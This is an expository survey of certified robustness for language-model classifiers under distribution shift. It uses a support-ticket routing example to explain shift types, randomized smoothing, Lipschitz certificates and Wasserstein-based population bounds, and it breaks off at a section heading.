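# Certified robustness of language models under distribution shift

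## What distribution shift is and what a certificate promises

Certified robustness is the area of machine learning concerned with proofs about how a trained model behaves. A certificate is a proved or high-confidence bound on that behaviour over a stated set of inputs or distributions. For example, it may prove that changing up to two letters in a given sentence will not alter a classifier's answer. Researchers developed most such proofs to guard against adversaries who alter an input to make a model fail. Models in ordinary use face distribution shift, a difference between the data they receive and the data used to train or test them. It is called drift when it builds up over time. For language models, which are neural networks that read and write text, the problems of adversarial inputs and distribution shift overlap only partly.

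### How support tickets change

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort support tickets into two queues, billing and technical. Before launch, the company tests the model on a calibration set of tickets labelled by staff, of which 90% are billing and 10% are technical. Here x is the text of a ticket, y is the correct queue, p gives the probabilities at calibration, and q gives the probabilities in use. Without shift, p and q agree on every pair (x, y).

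Customers may change how they write. A new phone app, for example, might bring in short messages full of abbreviations and typos, but a complaint about a double charge still belongs in billing. This is covariate shift, in which q(x) differs from p(x) but q(y | x) = p(y | x). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of two social-media platforms where the mix of posts differs, but a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on both.

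The proportions of ticket types can also change. Suppose half of the tickets are technical after a faulty software update. Each kind of ticket reads as it did before, so p(x | y) stays the same and only p(y) changes. This is called label shift or prior probability shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* describes the difference from covariate shift as subtle, and ambiguous tickets illustrate it. If the message "it won't go through" is equally common among billing and technical tickets, then at calibration it belongs in billing nine times in ten, because nine tickets in ten do. After the update it belongs there only half the time, although no rule has changed. Changed proportions would also be a case of covariate shift if every text determined its queue, but ambiguous texts do not. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier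 theories for assuming one fixed right answer per input, which excludes hidden factors and labelling noise.

New topics are a harder case. For example, the company might open a marketplace and start receiving disputes between buyers and sellers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) counts a newly added class as label shift, but the usual formula fits it badly because p(x | y) cannot "stay the same" when the calibration set had no examples of y.

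Finally, the company may decide that refunds for outages now go to the technical team. The same text then has a new right answer, so q(y | x) differs from p(y | x). This is concept shift. In its textbook form, p(x) does not change, so the incoming texts alone cannot reveal the shift.

Real drift usually combines covariate shift and label shift. An outage, for example, brings new wording and new label proportions in the same week. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that these two assumptions are arguably the most popular, partly because they are easy to compute with, but that critics find either one alone insufficient for common tasks.

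### What a test score is worth afterwards

Suppose the model misroutes 2% of billing tickets and 20% of technical ones. At calibration its overall error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If the company observes that rate on 1,000 held-out tickets (ones not used in training), Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one, adds a margin of 3.9 percentage points. The company can then state with 95% confidence that the true error is below 7.7%. After the faulty update, the queues are half and half and the error is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%, well over the bound, even though the model's error rate on each kind of ticket hasn't changed.

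A bigger test would not have helped. With 10,000 tickets, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points, but the estimate still describes the old mix. The inequality assumes that test tickets and future tickets are independent draws from one distribution, and a shift breaks that assumption. Conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers containing the right one with a chosen probability, needs a similar assumption about how past and future data are related.

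### The parts of a certificate

Every certificate has three parts: a property, a set over which the property holds, and the assumptions behind the proof. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) is a recent example. It certifies language models used as judges that label another model's outputs safe or unsafe.

- The property is an upper limit on the judge's average error.
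- The set contains a single distribution, the prompts and responses that arise from one fixed generator with fixed decoding settings, a fixed system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and a fixed distribution of user prompts.
- The main assumptions are that the labelled sample consists of independent draws from that distribution, and that nobody used the sample to choose the underlying model. The confidence level is 95%.

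Lamb and colleagues' bound combines the judge's error on the sample with a penalty for the number of bits needed to encode its fine-tuning, so compact adjustments get tighter bounds. On BeaverTails, a benchmark of about 300,000 labelled pairs, the common fine-tuning method LoRA gave a bound of 1.000, which is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. The most compact variant lowered the bound to between 0.169 and 0.226, depending on the judge. These bounds are good, but they apply to only one distribution. If the prompts change, Lamb and colleagues require the bound to be recalculated on a labelled sample from the new distribution, which operators tend to lack in the first weeks of a shift.

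Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the usual certificate for a single input bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, but does not show that the prediction is correct. They imagine a classifier that gives the same answer to everything, which certifies every input and is useless. In the ticket example, a model that always answers "billing" has an unlimited certified radius, which is the largest change to an input for which the prediction provably stays the same. Its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified to a stated radius, is 90% at calibration and 50% after the faulty update. The proofs about single tickets all remain valid, but certified accuracy still falls because it is an average over a test distribution.

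*SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), separates deterministic from probabilistic verification. A deterministic method must withhold the certificate whenever some input in the set would change the answer. A probabilistic method must do so with high probability, 99.9% in the survey's example. The remaining 0.1% allows for error from the method's own random draws, as in randomized smoothing, which predicts from many randomly altered copies of an input. The 95% in the judge certificate instead reflects the random choice of labelled examples. Neither percentage accounts for the risk that tomorrow's tickets come from a different distribution.

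A missing certificate is weaker evidence of fragility than a certificate is of robustness, because many methods fail to certify an input both when it is fragile and when the method is too crude to prove it robust. Methods that fail only when a counterexample exists have to solve an NP-complete problem, and the survey found that this keeps them from scaling to commonly used network sizes.

The last distinction is whether a guarantee covers one input or an average over many. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) computed both kinds for three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, under random keyboard typos, odd Unicode characters and stray markup. Their per-example certificate starts from a clean prompt with a known answer and covers at least 90% of its randomly altered versions. Their population-level guarantee covers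 altered versions of new examples from the same distribution and doesn't require the clean originals. For Qwen-3-8B, the better of two inequalities certified 32.4% of examples individually, and the population-level guarantee was 19.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 8.8% and 3.0%. A model with a low guarantee can still be robust. On tasks that Zhou and colleagues picked because alterations hurt performance, these changes reduced Qwen's balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) by an average of 2.8%, far less than a 19.0% guarantee might suggest.

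### Four distances

Defining a certificate's set usually requires a measure of distance. For a single text, a common choice is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Changing "twice" to "twcie" takes two substitutions, so the distance is 2. Edit distance is a poor guide to meaning. "I can now log in" and "I can not log in" have opposite meanings but differ by one letter. "I was charged twice" and "You billed me two times" describe the same problem but share no words, and they are five edits apart even when each edit can change a whole word.

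The other three distances compare distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) defines total variation distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. When billing falls from 90% of tickets to 50%, the distance between the two mixes is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

Hellinger distance, H, also runs from 0 to 1 and is defined by H² = 1 − Σ√(pq), summed over all outcomes. For the same change in the mix, √(0.9 × 0.5) + √(0.1 × 0.5) is about 0.894, so H² is 0.106 and H is 0.325. Total variation is always at least H² and at most √2 × H, which is 0.46 here.

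Neither total variation nor Hellinger distance depends on how alike two outcomes are. If every customer swaps two letters somewhere, and none of the resulting texts has occurred before, both distances equal 1, their maximum, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Wasserstein distance takes similarity into account. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand and ask for the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. If edit distance measures how far a ticket moves, the letter swaps produce a Wasserstein distance of at most 2, since each ticket moves by two edits. For the outage, which changes the mix of tickets, suppose that turning any billing ticket into any technical one takes 30 edits. Then 40% of the tickets must move by 30 edits each, and the distance is 0.4 × 30 = 12. The outage is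 therefore the larger shift by Wasserstein distance, even though the typos are larger by total variation.

### The worst distribution in a set

With a distance in hand, one can ask how badly a model could do on any distribution within reach. That set of distributions is the ambiguity set, U. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses the model parameters θ by their worst expected loss over it:

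min over θ of [ max over Q in U of E_Q ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, such as 1 for a misrouted ticket and 0 otherwise, and E_Q is its average when examples are drawn from Q. Certifying a trained model involves only the inner maximization. We hold θ fixed and find an upper bound on the maximum.

The worst-case error depends on which kinds of shift U allows as much as on how large they can be. If U contains every mix of the two familiar queues within total variation 0.4 of calibration, the technical share can reach 50%, and the worst error is 11%, as before. If U instead contains every distribution over texts within the same 0.4, the worst one moves 40% of the total probability from tickets the model sorts correctly to tickets it gets wrong, for an error of 3.8% + 40% = 43.8%. The second bound covers far more kinds of change, but it is too loose to be of much use to a support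 manager.

Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (2024) recounts that Scarf found the demand distribution that maximized costs, and then the order quantity that minimized those maximum costs. Allen Soyster's robust optimization of 1973 dropped probabilities and guarded against the worst single value. From 2013 onwards, researchers defined ambiguity sets as neighbourhoods of the observed data, measured by distances like those above, and duality theorems made the inner maximum tractable for Wasserstein neighbourhoods. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) applies the Wasserstein version to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

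### From attackers to accidents

A worst-case bound holds regardless of how the input was produced. Cullen and colleagues stress that certified guarantees do not depend on the particular attack, and by the same logic they do not require an attacker, since a typo can produce the same string as a deliberate letter swap. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) goes further and treats adversarial edits as one kind of distribution shift, with character edits imitating everyday typos.

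The argument holds in full for typos. A customer means to write ticket x but sends x′, which is at most two edits away. If the prediction for x′ has a certified radius of at least two edits, the prediction for x must be the same, because x lies inside that radius. So the model can be wrong about x′ only if it would have been wrong about x, or if x′ lacks such a certificate. If the error on clean tickets is 3.8% and, say, 15% of incoming tickets are uncertified, the error after the shift is at most 18.8%, whatever the pattern of the typos. The argument also requires that the typos leave the correct queue unchanged, although a single edit that turns "now" into "not" can change it, and that the tickets customers *mean* to write still follow the calibration distribution.

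A drawback of this generality is that the worst case may be a text no customer would ever send. For this reason, Li, Liu and colleagues doubt that adversarial robustness is a good proxy for realistic conditions. The larger problem is that most of the changes in the ticket example are not small edits. A marketplace dispute differs from a billing complaint by more than a few misspellings. An outage changes how many tickets of each kind arrive without changing any single ticket. And when the company reassigns refunds, a certificate for the old answer is worse than useless, because it proves that small edits will not change an answer that is now wrong.

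## Proofs that a single text can be edited without changing the answer

A certificate for one text has to cover every allowed variant, and there can be too many to check one by one. A 20-word support ticket with four acceptable substitutes for each word has 5²⁰ versions, about 95 trillion. The methods below instead bound the model's outputs on all the versions together. These bounds are valid but often too cautious to certify a text, even when no substitution would change the answer.

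### Boxes of word embeddings

An early approach was interval bound propagation (IBP), which Robin Jia and colleagues applied to word substitutions in 2019. They used a list of allowed substitutes for each word and drew a box around the embeddings of the word and its substitutes, where an embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gives the rules for passing such a box through a network.

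Suppose a ticket reads "My card was charged twice today" and embeddings have only two numbers. "Card" is at (0.8, 0.1), and its allowed substitutes are "account" at (0.6, 0.1) and "Visa" at (0.9, 0.3). The box then runs from 0.6 to 0.9 in the first number and from 0.1 to 0.3 in the second. If the next layer computes twice the first number, minus the second, minus 0.5, its lowest value over the box uses the lowest first number and the highest second number, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4. Its highest value is 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.2.

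The general rule is the same. For a layer that computes Wx + b, with inputs between l and u, the limits are

lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. Many networks follow each such layer with a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and the same operation on the two limits gives the new limits. Repeating this through every layer produces limits on the final scores. If the lowest possible billing score is above the highest possible technical score, no combination of allowed substitutions can change the answer.

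The bounds this gives are loose. The lower limit of 0.4 occurs at the corner (0.6, 0.3), which isn't the embedding of any of the three words. Their true minimum is 0.6. This looseness can build up from layer to layer, and Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, say it makes IBP hard to scale even to BERT, a language model far smaller than today's.

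IBP also needs texts of a fixed length, so it can't handle an added or missing word. It needs the list of substitutes too, because if any word could replace any other, each box would have to hold the whole vocabulary, and the certificate would have to cover every sentence of the same length. Zeng and colleagues object that defenders don't know in advance which synonyms an attacker will use. Drift raises the same problem without an attacker, because the support company can't list in advance the abbreviations that a new phone app will bring.

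### Votes over damaged copies

Randomized smoothing works without a list of synonyms or access to the network's internals. RanMASK, Zeng and colleagues' version for text, replaces a random selection of words with a blank marker and runs an ordinary classifier on the result. It repeats this on many copies of the text and takes the majority answer as its prediction. If someone has changed only a few words, most copies hide some or all of them, so the changed words have limited influence on the vote.

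*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes words instead of hiding them. Because the resulting copies of the text vary in length, its certificate can cover insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, which are the three kinds of edit that edit distance counts.

The radius follows from a short argument. Let p be the probability of deleting each word, and compare the ticket with another version that differs in r words. With probability pʳ, all r of those words disappear, and then the remaining text is the same whichever version we started from. The two votes can therefore differ only in the other 1 − pʳ of cases. At worst, every one of those cases moves from billing to technical. Billing's share falls by at most 1 − pʳ and technical's rises by at most the same amount, so a lead of g for billing is safe as long as

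g > 2(1 − pʳ), which means r < log(1 − g/2) / log p.

Insertions and deletions complicate the proof because they change the text's length. Huang and colleagues prove that substitutions are the worst case, so the formula covers any mixture of r edits.

Suppose p is 0.9, and on one ticket billing gets 90% of the votes and technical gets 10%. The lead is 0.8, and log(0.6) / log(0.9) is 4.85, so the certified radius is four words. Four edits can shift at most 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4% of the votes, which would still leave billing ahead by 55.6% to 44.4%. Five edits can shift up to 41.0%, so technical could win by 51% to 49%.

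Nobody knows the exact vote shares, because a long ticket has too many possible copies to try. Huang and colleagues draw 1,000 copies to choose the answer and 4,000 to estimate the shares, then use a low estimate for the winner and a high one for the runner-up. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence, so a company that certified 1,000 tickets this way should expect up to 50 radii to be too large because of unlucky draws.

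The formula also puts a ceiling on the radius. Even a unanimous vote has a lead of only 1, and log(0.5) / log(0.9) is 6.58, so deleting 90% of words can never certify more than six edits. The only way to certify more is to delete more. Huang and colleagues tested three deletion rates on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and these are the settings they highlight:

| Task | Average length in words | Words deleted | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius in word edits |
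|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam (Spam-assassin) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The medians for spam and unreliable news are at the maximum, so the classifier was close to unanimous on at least half of those texts. Edits are counted by whole words, so a word with three typos counts as one edit, but a stray space that turns "refund" into "re fund" counts as two because it changes one word and adds another.

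Certifying a text took between 2.4 and 5.8 seconds on a data-centre GPU at the 90% deletion rate. The delay continues after testing because the certificate applies to the majority vote, not the original classifier, so a company that wants the guarantee has to use the vote for every real ticket.

### Masking and reordering

RanMASK's arithmetic is slightly different because it keeps a fixed number of words, k out of h. If d words have changed, the probability that a copy shows at least one of them is

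Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h. For a 20-word ticket with two words kept and four changed, Δ is 36.8%. Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor β, the share of those copies that originally voted for the winning answer. A copy that had already voted technical can't take a vote away from billing. The answer is safe if billing's share minus βΔ stays above one half. With a 90% vote for billing and β at its maximum of 1, four changes leave 53.2% and five leave 45.3%, so the radius is again four.

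Zeng and colleagues used RanMASK, which hides a share of the words in a text, to certify more than half of the texts in AG-News against any change to five words. They also certified more than half of those in SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, against any change to two. When Huang and colleagues ran RanMASK on AG-News, the median number of word changes it certified against was two to four, depending on the share of words hidden. RanMASK certifies only substitutions, so its guarantee doesn't cover added words, such as a "Hello" at the start of a customer's support ticket.

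In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) tried to cover synonyms, reordering, insertion and deletion in one framework. They treat each edit as a rearrangement of the embeddings combined with a change to their values, and choose a type of random noise to suit it. The noise for synonyms favours words with similar embeddings, and the noise for deletion sets some embeddings to zero. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% with BERT and an older type of network, on news topics and two sets of reviews.

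That figure is hard to translate into edits. Text-CRS limits the total distance that words move, and deleting the first word of a ticket moves every later word one place forward. Huang and colleagues calculate that one deletion from a text of n words can require a total movement of 2(n − 1), counting the blank that moves to the end. Text-CRS can certify a movement of at most n for deletions. In a 20-word ticket, one deletion can require a movement of 38, but Text-CRS can certify only 20. Its certified radius against arbitrary deletions or insertions is therefore zero for any text longer than two words.

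### A certificate from one pass

LipsLev, a method from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, needs only one run per text and leaves no chance of error, whereas smoothing needs thousands of runs and leaves a small one. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If one character edit can change the difference between the billing and technical scores by at most G, and billing is ahead by m, then m/G or fewer edits cannot put technical ahead. The certified radius is therefore m/G, rounded down.

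G is the product of the bounds for each layer of the network. In the embedding layer, inserting or deleting a character adds or removes one embedding, and a substitution swaps one for another, so the bound is the size of the largest embedding or the largest distance between any two, whichever is greater. The next layer is convolutional and slides a window of fixed width along the text. One changed character appears in as many windows as the window is wide, so this layer's bound is the sum of the sizes of the weights at every position in the window. The last layer's bound depends on how much the weights for the two answers differ.

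Networks trained in the usual way have a G too large to be useful. On SST-2, they reached 86% to 89% accuracy, but G ranged from 129 to 2,850 and LipsLev certified none of their answers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer by its own bound during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. With G at 1, a lead of 2.3 certifies two edits.

On AG-News, the best of these networks classified 74.80% of texts correctly. LipsLev verified 38.80% of texts as correct and stable at an edit distance of 1, and 13.93% at a distance of 2. At distance 1, the researchers could also check every variant individually, up to 85,686 for a single text. This took 29 seconds per text, compared with about 0.01 seconds for LipsLev. The full check found that 62.07% of texts were stable, so LipsLev failed to certify more than a third of the stable texts.

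The loss of accuracy is a bigger obstacle. Huang and colleagues' smoothed RoBERTa reached 93.3% on the same task. LipsLev works only for small convolutional networks. Almost all current language models are transformers, whose Lipschitz constant has no upper limit. LipsLev also has no bound for the step that splits text into tokens, the chunks of a few characters that transformers read.

### What smoothing does to a text

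Smoothing works with a transformer of any size because it needs only the model's answers, but the texts the model has to answer are unusual. If each word of the 14-word ticket "I was charged twice for my March invoice and want one payment refunded please" has a 90% chance of being deleted, a copy might read "invoice" or "was my", and about 23% of the copies are empty. In effect, smoothing creates its own covariate shift, from ordinary tickets to fragments of tickets.

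Huang et al. and Zeng et al. deal with this by training their classifiers on damaged text. This training helps only while the damaged copies still contain evidence of the correct label. When 99% of words were deleted, the accuracy of Huang et al.'s classifier on AG-News fell to 25%, the same as guessing among the four topics.

For short messages, the problem starts much earlier. If a ticket has six words or fewer and the deletion rate is 90%, more than half of its copies are empty (0.9⁶ is 53%). The classifier's answer for empty text then wins the vote, so all such tickets go to the same queue, whatever they say. Huang and colleagues' shortest dataset averages 38 words, so this effect is barely visible in their accuracy figures. It would matter a great deal to a company whose new app encourages customers to write short messages such as "charged twice pls fix".

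### What has reached large language models

Customers often cannot retrain a commercial language model on damaged text because they can reach the model only over the internet. Jiabao Ji and colleagues (2024) proposed self-denoising, in which the model itself repairs the text by filling in the hidden words and then classifies the result. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) object that nothing checks whether the filled-in words fit the original meaning, and that every copy needs extra calls to the model.

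CluCERT replaces the model's guesses with synonyms from a dictionary and from nearby embeddings. It shortens each text to its most important words before making altered copies, then groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group. Wang and colleagues tested it on ChatGPT-3.5, a model several generations old, with 1,000 altered copies per text. The average radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 (compared with 1.38 for self-denoising), 3.51 on AG-News (compared with 3.08) and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems (compared with 0.92). CluCERT was also about 6.8 times faster than self-denoising.

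These radii are better read as estimates than as proofs, for several reasons. One is that Wang and colleagues set their counterpart of RanMASK's β equal to the winner's overall share of the vote, which assumes that a copy's answer doesn't depend on whether it shows a changed word. That assumption fails when the changed words are the ones that determine the answer. Suppose a 20-word ticket has two words kept per copy and 91% of the votes are for billing. With β at 0.91, five changes leave billing with 50.3%, and the ticket passes. But if the five words include "charged" and "refund", and every copy that shows any of the five votes for billing, then β should be 1 and the guaranteed share is only 46.3%.

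The synonyms also break the proof's assumption that two versions of a text give the same copy whenever their kept words agree. This holds if the filler uses only the kept words, but a synonym depends on the hidden word it replaces, so changing that word can change the copy. The shortening step matters too, because the radius applies to the shortened text, and an edit to the full ticket could change which words remain.

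Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) stay closer to the original proof in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. Earlier versions of their work used the name DiffTextPure. Since a language model can produce any text, they had to decide what counts as the output staying the same. They considered certifying the safety of the model's whole response but expected useful radii to be hard to get, so they certified a simpler component, a safety detector that labels prompts as harmful or harmless.

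With GPT-4o as the detector and some of the original tokens replaced by random ones, the average radius was 2.02 tokens on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. With the much smaller Llama-3-8B it was 6.41, but in an easier setting where only one block of the prompt could change. Both radii count token substitutions. Chen and colleagues note elsewhere that a single extra space can change how a text splits into tokens. Misspelling "twice" as "twcie" may therefore add tokens, and the misspelled text would then lie outside the certified set, however large the radius.

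Chen and colleagues also show that a better proof could not improve these numbers much. They treat the detector as unknown except for its average score on the damaged copies, then find the detector with that score that would do worst on an edited prompt. This detector gives high scores to the copies that the original prompt is much more likely to produce than the edited prompt is. Any larger guarantee based only on the average score would be false for this detector. Proving larger radii would therefore require some knowledge of how the model works inside, which smoothing was meant to avoid.

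SmoothLLM is a defence that randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt. Researchers published a probabilistic guarantee for it in 2025, but the guarantee rests on an assumption whose numbers come from observed attacks. It is therefore reliable only to the extent that future attacks resemble past ones, a dependence on past data that a worst-case proof normally avoids. Observed attacks are also little help in predicting the effect of a new app or a software outage.

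### Edits that ought to change the answer

All of these proofs assume that the certified texts should share one answer. In the embedding example, the box around "card" also contains the point (0.7, 0.2). Suppose this is the embedding of "phone", which is not on the list of substitutes. The proof then also covers "My phone was charged twice today", which is a complaint about a battery and belongs in the technical queue.

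Edit distance has the same weakness, and here we can quantify it exactly. The card ticket and the phone ticket differ by one word. If a model sorts both correctly, neither can have a certified radius of one word, because that radius would include the other ticket, which has a different answer. More generally, if two tickets get different answers, their radii must add up to less than the number of edits between them. Otherwise some text on the way from one to the other would lie inside both radii, and the model would have to give it two different answers. An accurate classifier must therefore have small radii wherever changing a few words changes the correct answer.

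Mathematics problems are an extreme case because a one-word edit, such as changing "3 boxes" to "5 boxes", usually changes the solution. If every number in a problem affects the answer, a model that solves the problem and its variants correctly has a radius of zero. CluCERT's average radius of 1.16 on GSM8K therefore can't be a guarantee against arbitrary substitutions unless the model's answers often don't depend on the numbers. It more plausibly measures stability when synonyms replace words, which is a useful but much weaker guarantee.

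Huang and colleagues acknowledge the issue for film reviews, where a single adjective can decide the verdict and where smoothing reduced accuracy the most. Length matters, though, because changing two words easily reverses the verdict of a five-word review but seldom that of a 231-word one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the AG-News texts they could verify averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the others, and they suggest that one edit changes the meaning of a long text less.

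### Stable answers that are wrong

Even when the edits are harmless, the certified answer can be wrong, as in Cullen and colleagues' example of a classifier that always gives the same answer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried penalizing large Lipschitz constants during training, as an alternative to dividing each layer by its bound. On SST-2, the heaviest penalty produced a network with 56.2% accuracy and 55.7% verified accuracy, about what a network would score by giving every input the same answer. The corresponding network from their preferred method had 62.8% accuracy but only 7.3% verified accuracy, so ranking the two by verified accuracy would favor the less useful network.

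Heavier smoothing can also increase the certified radius while reducing accuracy. When Huang and colleagues raised the deletion rate on spam from 90% to 99%, the median radius grew from 6 to 25 words, but accuracy fell from 97.8% to 84.2%. Chen and colleagues' certificate for safety detectors guarantees that an edited version of a harmful prompt will still set off the detector, but it doesn't limit false alarms on harmless prompts.

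*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends these local certificates. ℓp refers to standard ways of measuring a change to a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image. The paper argues that stability under small changes is a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses, and that proofs can end the cycle in which each new attack defeats the last defence. This is compatible with Cullen and colleagues' objection, because a minimum requirement need not be sufficient.

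The argument is more convincing for images than for text, because a slight change to every pixel almost never turns one object into another. It also works well for typos. If misspelling "twice" as "twcie" sends a ticket to the wrong queue, the classifier has a fault, whatever its average accuracy. But requiring the answer to stay the same when whole words are replaced is sometimes too strict, since a model that can't tell "card" from "phone" would meet that requirement more easily than one that can.

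Local certificates have a practical advantage under drift because the company can compute a radius for each ticket as it arrives, without waiting for staff to label it. But if the model has never seen a dispute between two marketplace users, it could send such a ticket to the wrong queue even when that answer is certified against six edits.

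## Proofs that accuracy survives a bounded shift of the whole population

A support manager wants to know how many tickets a model will send to the right queue next month. Certificates for single texts partly answer this, although each covers only one ticket. If customers change each ticket by at most r edits and its correct queue stays the same, the model still correctly routes every ticket that counted towards its certified accuracy at radius r. That certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy over every distribution that such edits can produce.

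The best LipsLev network's accuracy on the news texts therefore can't drop below 38.80% as long as no text contains more than one typo.

That condition is hard to meet in practice, because a single customer who rewrites a complaint from scratch violates it. A bound on Wasserstein distance relaxes the condition by limiting only the average change, so a few tickets may change a lot if most change little.

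### From every ticket to the average ticket

Suppose tickets change by ε edits on average. Edits come in whole numbers, so a ticket that leaves its radius of r must have moved by at least r + 1. If a share s of tickets do this, they contribute at least s(r + 1) to the average, so s can be at most ε/(r + 1). In the worst case, all of them are tickets that the model used to get right. This gives

accuracy after the shift ≥ certified accuracy at r − ε/(r + 1).

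The inequality holds for every r, so the company can use whichever r guarantees the highest accuracy. If a model has a certified accuracy of 80% at two edits, and tickets change by one edit on average, at most a third of the tickets can change by three or more edits. Accuracy is therefore at least about 46.7%.

This bound is valid but loose, because it counts every ticket with a radius below two as an error without subtracting anything from the allowed shift, and then applies the full allowed shift to the remaining tickets.

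### A price for each edit

Duality, a standard tool of optimization, removes the waste. Finding the worst distribution directly means searching through infinitely many of them. The dual form replaces that search with one over a single number, γ, which acts as a price per unit of movement. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use it in this form:

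max over Q within distance ε of P of E_Q ℓ(z) = min over γ ≥ 0 of [ γε + E_P φ_γ(z₀) ],

where φ_γ(z₀) = max over z of [ ℓ(z) − γ c(z₀, z) ].

Here z₀ is an original example with its label, z is a changed version, ℓ is the loss, and c measures how far z has moved from z₀. For one example, φ_γ is the largest value an opponent could reach for the loss minus a penalty based on c.

A certificate needs only the upper bound in this theorem, which has a short proof. By the definition of φ_γ, the loss ℓ(z) is at most φ_γ(z₀) + γ c(z₀, z). We pair each new ticket z with an old ticket z₀ so that the average movement is ε, and average both sides over these pairs. The left side becomes the error after the shift, and the right side becomes E_P φ_γ + γε. Every γ ≥ 0 therefore gives an upper bound on that error. The harder half of the theorem shows that the best γ makes this bound equal to the worst-case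 error.

For the tickets, let ℓ be 1 for a misrouted ticket and 0 otherwise, and let c be the edit distance, or infinity if the correct queue changes. A ticket that the model already gets wrong has φ_γ = 1. Spoiling a correct ticket with certified radius R takes at least R + 1 edits, so its φ_γ is at most 1 − γ(R + 1), or zero if that is negative. Setting γ to 1/(r + 1) and writing A(k) for certified accuracy at radius k, we get

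accuracy after the shift ≥ [ A(0) + A(1) + … + A(r) − ε ] / (r + 1).

The table applies both bounds to invented but plausible certified accuracies, with an average of one edit per ticket.

| r | Certified accuracy at r | First bound | Bound from duality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | vacuous | vacuous |
| 1 | 90% | 40.0% | 43.0% |
| 2 | 80% | 46.7% | 55.3% |
| 3 | 65% | 40.0% | 57.8% |
| 4 | 45% | 25.0% | 55.2% |

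We can check the best figure, 57.8%, by working out how an opponent would allocate the edits. An opponent with an average of one edit per ticket would start with the tickets that take the fewest edits to spoil. Spoiling the 6% of tickets with radius 0 uses 0.06 of the budget, the 10% with radius 1 use 0.20, and the 15% with radius 2 use 0.45. The remaining 0.29 is enough to spoil another 7.25% of tickets at four edits each. Accuracy falls by 38.25 points, from 96% to 57.75%.

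### Training against the worst shift

Sinha and colleagues worked with networks for which nobody had computed a radius, so they had to find φ_γ another way. Computing φ_γ requires a maximization that is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so they replaced the ReLUs with smooth functions and used squared distance as the cost. If the slope of the loss can't change too quickly, subtracting a large enough multiple γ of the squared distance leaves a function with a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. The method therefore has a guarantee only for large γ, which corresponds to small shifts.

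The training procedure moves each example to its peak, then updates the network on the moved version. This takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The certificate holds with high probability for every ε and γ at once, and has three terms: γε, the average of φ_γ over the training data, and an error term that shrinks with more data but grows with the complexity of the network.

The error term is the certificate's weak point. Sinha and colleagues warn that the bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and they left the term out when they plotted the certificate against measured worst-case losses. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the single-peak condition held for 98% of training images. Their network resisted small perturbations at least as well as networks trained with rival methods, but some of those networks resisted large perturbations better.

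A company with a finished model can avoid most of this problem. If it fixes γ in advance and computes φ_γ on fresh labelled tickets, the average is a sample mean of numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then adds 3.9 points for 1,000 tickets, the same as without any shift.

The uphill search is harder to apply to text because a word can't change by a small amount. The search can run on embeddings instead, but the bound would be too loose, for the same reason that bounds from interval bound propagation are.

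### Three steps from one example to a population

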